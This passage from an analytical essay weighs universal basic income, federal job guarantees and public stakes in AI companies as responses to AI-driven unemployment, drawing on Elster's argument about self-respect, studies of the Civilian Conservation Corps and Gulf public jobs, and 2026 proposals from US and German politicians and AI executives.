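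People who value jobs for companionship or purpose would want some of the money spent on things other than payments. Holding back $500 of each adult's $12,000 a year, or about $42 a month, would raise $135 billion a year. That could pay for adult education, sports clubs and libraries, and for staff to organise and train volunteers for places such as hospices. People who already have plenty of friends and hobbies might reasonably prefer to receive the extra $42 a month.

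The choice of income support also depends on health care, childcare and the strength of the norm to work. In the United States many people get health insurance through their employer, so a dismissed agent who had to buy her own could spend much of a basic income on it. A UBI of $12,000 is therefore worth more to someone without a job if they live in a country with free health care. Chan and colleagues expect a UBI to come closer to being enough where the norm to work is weak, because the payment would have less lost standing to make up for.

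### Elster on jobs and self-respect

If cash can't give people standing, a government might create jobs that do, but Jon Elster argued in "Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?" (1988) that this would defeat itself. People gain self-respect from a job because somebody wants what they produce, so they have no reason to feel useful if they know the government created the job mainly to make them feel that way.

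Elster had written elsewhere about states that are essentially by-products, which people can reach only by aiming at something else. Trying hard to fall asleep can keep people awake, for example, and trying to act naturally can make them look stiff. He thought self-respect was similar. A woman who repairs wheelchairs gets it by concentrating on the wheelchairs. If her supervisor told her that nobody would ever use them and that the workshop existed for her morale, the work would probably humiliate her.

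The objection does not apply to wages, and it hardly applies to daily structure or company, since even a pointless job has set hours and coworkers. It also allows for the government to have mixed motives. Suppose a public carer costs $52,000 a year and families value her care at $45,000. The government might spend the other $7,000 because it thinks having a job is good for her, and she can still see that the families need her. If they valued her care at only $5,000, she would have much more reason to think the job was charity.

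Researchers created the surveyors' jobs in the Bangladesh camps to study how employment affects people, and the surveyors still benefited. But the surveyors had reason to think that aid organisations wanted the information they collected. A government can't rely on workers to believe for long that their work is wanted if nobody uses it.

#### The Civilian Conservation Corps

The best-documented American example is the Civilian Conservation Corps, the New Deal programme that Sperling admires. Its young men lived in camps, planted trees and built roads and parks. Anna Aizer and her co-authors followed the men's records over their lifetimes. Chan and colleagues report that, in this study, taking part raised lifetime earnings by 4.6%, added about one year to a man's life and made the men taller.

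Aizer and her co-authors mainly compared men who served for longer with men who left sooner. Some may have left because they were ill or had found a better job, so the researchers had to adjust for this. They found no short-run improvement in wages or employment. A government that judged the Corps after two or three years would have concluded that it did nothing for the men's careers.

These results don't refute Elster, because the Corps did work that the public wanted and the men had good reason to be proud of it. The results also don't show that pride benefited the men. Nobody measured their self-respect, and the camps also provided regular meals and medical care. Better food may help hungry young men grow taller and live longer even if they see no value in their work. The same study found similar results in a randomised experiment from the 1990s with Job Corps, a modern programme for young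 people. But Job Corps mostly provides education and training, often with housing, so the benefits may not come from having a public job.

The Corps's results do support spending a good deal on young people who can't get started in work. An extra 4.6% on lifetime earnings of $1.5 million would be $69,000. The 23-year-old might gain something similar from a well-run public job or training, provided employers still wanted workers for the rest of her career.

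#### Public jobs in the Gulf states

The Gulf states look like a harder case for Elster. In 2001 the public sector employed more than 60% of the national workforce in most of them, and about 90% in the United Arab Emirates. These jobs were partly a way to share oil money, and the workload was often light. Yet Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. Many young people would rather wait unemployed for a government post than take a private job.

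However, the public jobs also paid better and were more secure, so people had reason to prefer them even if they found the work pointless. Satisfaction with life is also different from self-respect. A clerk with little to do may enjoy his salary, his free afternoons and his family's approval without believing that his office needs him. His job may also give him social status because other people want one like it. A job guarantee would offer less of this status, since anybody could have the job.

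The public jobs had kept people satisfied for decades without making them less dependent on the oil money. After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private employment, but many would not work for what private firms offered, and some lacked the skills. When governments cut subsidies on necessities and people protested, the authorities often responded by restricting civic life and increasing repression.

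If an American job guarantee paid far more than private employers, a later government that wanted to shrink it could face similar difficulties. A lower wage would reduce that risk, but would leave workers poorer and put less pressure on private firms. Choosing jobs that teach skills people can use elsewhere would also help.

If Elster is right, officials should start by finding work that needs doing. They could ask residents what their town lacks, hire people to provide it, and close projects whose results nobody uses. AI makes this harder because a machine may soon be able to do the useful work for less. Work in which people want a human being, such as keeping an old man company, will probably last longest.

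### Proposals made in 2026

#### Guaranteed and subsidised jobs

Ayanna Pressley reintroduced her resolution for a federal job guarantee on 17 September 2026. Her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) describes an enforceable legal right to a good job for every adult who wants one. The federal government would pay, and local authorities would run the programme with their communities. Workers would care for children and the elderly, build transport and protect the environment. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) puts the programme's minimum wage at $25 an hour, the same as in 2024.

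The 2024 version of the resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government*, would declare that the government has a duty to create jobs but would not itself create any. Pressley's case rests on income, bargaining power and equal access to work for people whom employers discriminate against. She also assumes that a job has a dignity of its own, but many communities want the kinds of work on her list done, which partly answers Elster's objection. The 2024 text keeps unemployment insurance and other benefits, so people would not have to take a public job to get help.

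It would also count unpaid care at home as useful work. If officials applied that rule generously, the agent might be able to nurse her father as her guaranteed job, and the scheme would then be close to Atkinson's participation income, but with much higher pay.

Other members of Congress would start smaller. Bonnie Watson Coleman's House bill, the *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026*, would fund pilot programmes. A Senate bill summarised by the tracker Congress Docket would place such pilots in areas where unemployment is at least one and a half times the national rate, and offer a job to every adult resident who applied. Chris Van Hollen's Ready to Work Act would pay for temporary jobs for the long-term unemployed, who number about two million (Brown, 2026, *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*). The money would go to people whom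 unemployment has probably harmed most, but the 23-year-old might have to be out of work for months before she qualified.

Greg Casar's bill would tax large AI companies to create jobs in building, infrastructure and care. According to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the tax would be based on their AI revenue or on the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process.) The tax rate would rise with unemployment. The tax is also meant to save some existing jobs by making automation less attractive. Like Sperling, Casar therefore treats employment itself as worth protecting. One weakness is that the rate depends on unemployment from any cause, so AI companies would pay more after a recession they did not cause.

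Mark Kelly's bill is closer to insurance for people changing careers. Supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, say the technology industry would pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. This assumes that most displaced people can find another job if they have money and time. The bill would help the agent if nurseries were hiring, but not much if AI had taken over most of the jobs she could train for.

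#### Cheques from the government

Elon Musk wants the federal government to send people a "universal HIGH INCOME" to deal with unemployment caused by AI, as Rajan (2026) reports in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*. Musk also predicts that within 10 to 20 years work will be optional, and that nobody will need to save because there will be no poverty. On this view, jobs matter only for the income they provide, and people would have to find social standing and daily structure for themselves. Anyone who followed the advice not to save would also depend completely on future payments, and would have nothing of their own if the government stopped paying.

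Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives more conditional support. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes an essay in which he says that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a UBI. Anthropic has also raised the idea of a "digital dividend" funded by taxing the AI sector. Despite its name, this would be closer to a grant than to a share in capital, because it would give recipients no ownership stake.

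In Germany, two ministers from the centre-right Christian Democrats expressed openness to a basic income in the autumn. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, suggested that it could cushion the disruption from AI, and *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026) reports that he was still considering the idea in October. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who has usually been cautious about it, said that the question deserves serious consideration, according to Mureithi. The Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* interpreted his comments at the government's Digital Summit as a hint of sympathy. Neither man's remarks amount to a commitment to introduce a basic income.

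Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's employment agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. If she is right, Germans will mostly need help moving between jobs, and wage insurance or training would suit them better than a permanent income for everyone. A basic income makes more sense as preparation in case she is wrong.

#### Shares in AI companies

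Sam Altman of OpenAI used to favour cash. Knight reports that by May 2026 he no longer thought fixed payments alone would be enough, and preferred a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", which would give people a share of the computing power that AI runs on. In an interview quoted by Rajan, he said he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", so that he felt part of something that would grow. Altman thus assumes that people want a stake as well as an income. An owner may have more standing than someone who lives on benefits, but owning a share in OpenAI would not mean that anyone needed the agent's help or expected her at work.

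In July, newspapers reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of its shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other leading AI companies to do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (Gooya News, 2026), which carries a Euronews report, puts the stake at $42.6 billion, based on investors' valuation of OpenAI in March. Senator Bernie Sanders considers the offer far too small and wants a one-off 50% tax on the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

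OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $158 per person if divided among 270 million adults. A fund that paid out 4% a year would send the agent $6.31 a year. Half of the company would bring her about $63 a year, less than two days' pay at the call centre. Shares in every large AI company would be worth more and might grow a great deal, but they would have to reach $300,000 per adult to pay $1,000 a month at the same 4% payout.

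Donald Trump has also shown interest in public ownership, and his government has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. But when he planned to meet AI companies in June, there was no legal mechanism for passing such shares on to citizens, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. If the government kept the shares, it would profit from the companies it is supposed to regulate, and the public would have to trust it to share the money.

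The companies have their own reasons to offer support. Euronews describes the 5% stake as an attempt to ease political pressure in Washington, and Mureithi warns that a guaranteed payment could win public acceptance of automation while a few owners keep most of the gains. The payments would help recipients whatever the companies' motives, but those motives are a reason to write the amount, and the right to receive it, into law while the companies still want something in return.
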